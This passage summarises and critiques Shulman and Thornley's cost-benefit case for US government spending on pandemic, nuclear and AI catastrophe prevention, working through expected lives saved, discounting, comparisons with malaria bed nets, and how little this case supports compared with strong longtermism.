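or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is steady. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They list precautions that the US government could take, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, steps to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and AI safety research. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

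American agencies decide whether a safety measure is worth its price by looking at what people will pay to reduce their own risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, then together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. The Department of Transportation's figures run from about $7 million to $16.5 million, with $11.8 million as its main estimate. Shulman and Thornley use the lowest:

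1. A cut of 0.1 percentage points saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.
2. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the benefit arrives only after ten years and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

That is well above the cost of $400 billion. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the precautions are worth funding for their sake alone. Shulman and Thornley actually think the precautions would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points. Using that figure, along with the main estimate of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

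The weakest step is the claim that the precautions would cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking us to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours, and saying that the precautions would surely prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, but a cut of that size is about 5% of the total risk, and some experts doubt that all of the nuclear measures would help. They also don't show that AI safety spending would pass a cost-benefit test by itself. It makes up at most $10 billion of the total cost, and nearly all the rest is for pandemics. Their argument for the pandemic spending is stronger. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic precautions cost.

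A philanthropist might still save more lives per dollar by funding bed nets. If we count people everywhere, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves at least 5 million lives for $400 billion, or about $80,000 each. A cut of 0.5 points would lower that to $16,000. The programme is a bargain for a government that routinely spends millions of dollars to save one of its citizens, but not for a donor who can save a child for $4,000, unless she can find parts of it that are much cheaper than average.

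### How much less this case supports

A case based on living people leaves out everyone who might be born later and whatever else we might lose with humanity, such as art, science and projects that took many generations. Because it counts only deaths, it also leaves out an AI takeover that most people survive.

It therefore justifies much less than strong longtermism does. To match malaria nets, $1 billion spent on reducing extinction risk has to save 250,000 lives in expectation. That requires cutting the risk by 1 in 32,000 if only the 8 billion people alive today count, but by only 1 in 4 quintillion if 10²⁴ lives are at stake.

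Shulman and Thornley think a government that gave future people so much weight would have to adopt policies that voters would never accept. Such a government might pay scientists to stay out of any field with even a slight risk, and build sealed underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. It would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for this. Shulman and Thornley argue that policies based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much, and that governments should fund extras such as refuges only as far as citizens will support them for the sake of future generations.

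Even if we ignore the far future, a single donor still has only a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe. If $1 billion cuts the risk by 1 in 32,000, a $10,000 gift has about a 1 in 3 billion chance of saving everyone alive. Its expected value is as high as that of giving the same amount for bed nets, but it will almost certainly save nobody.
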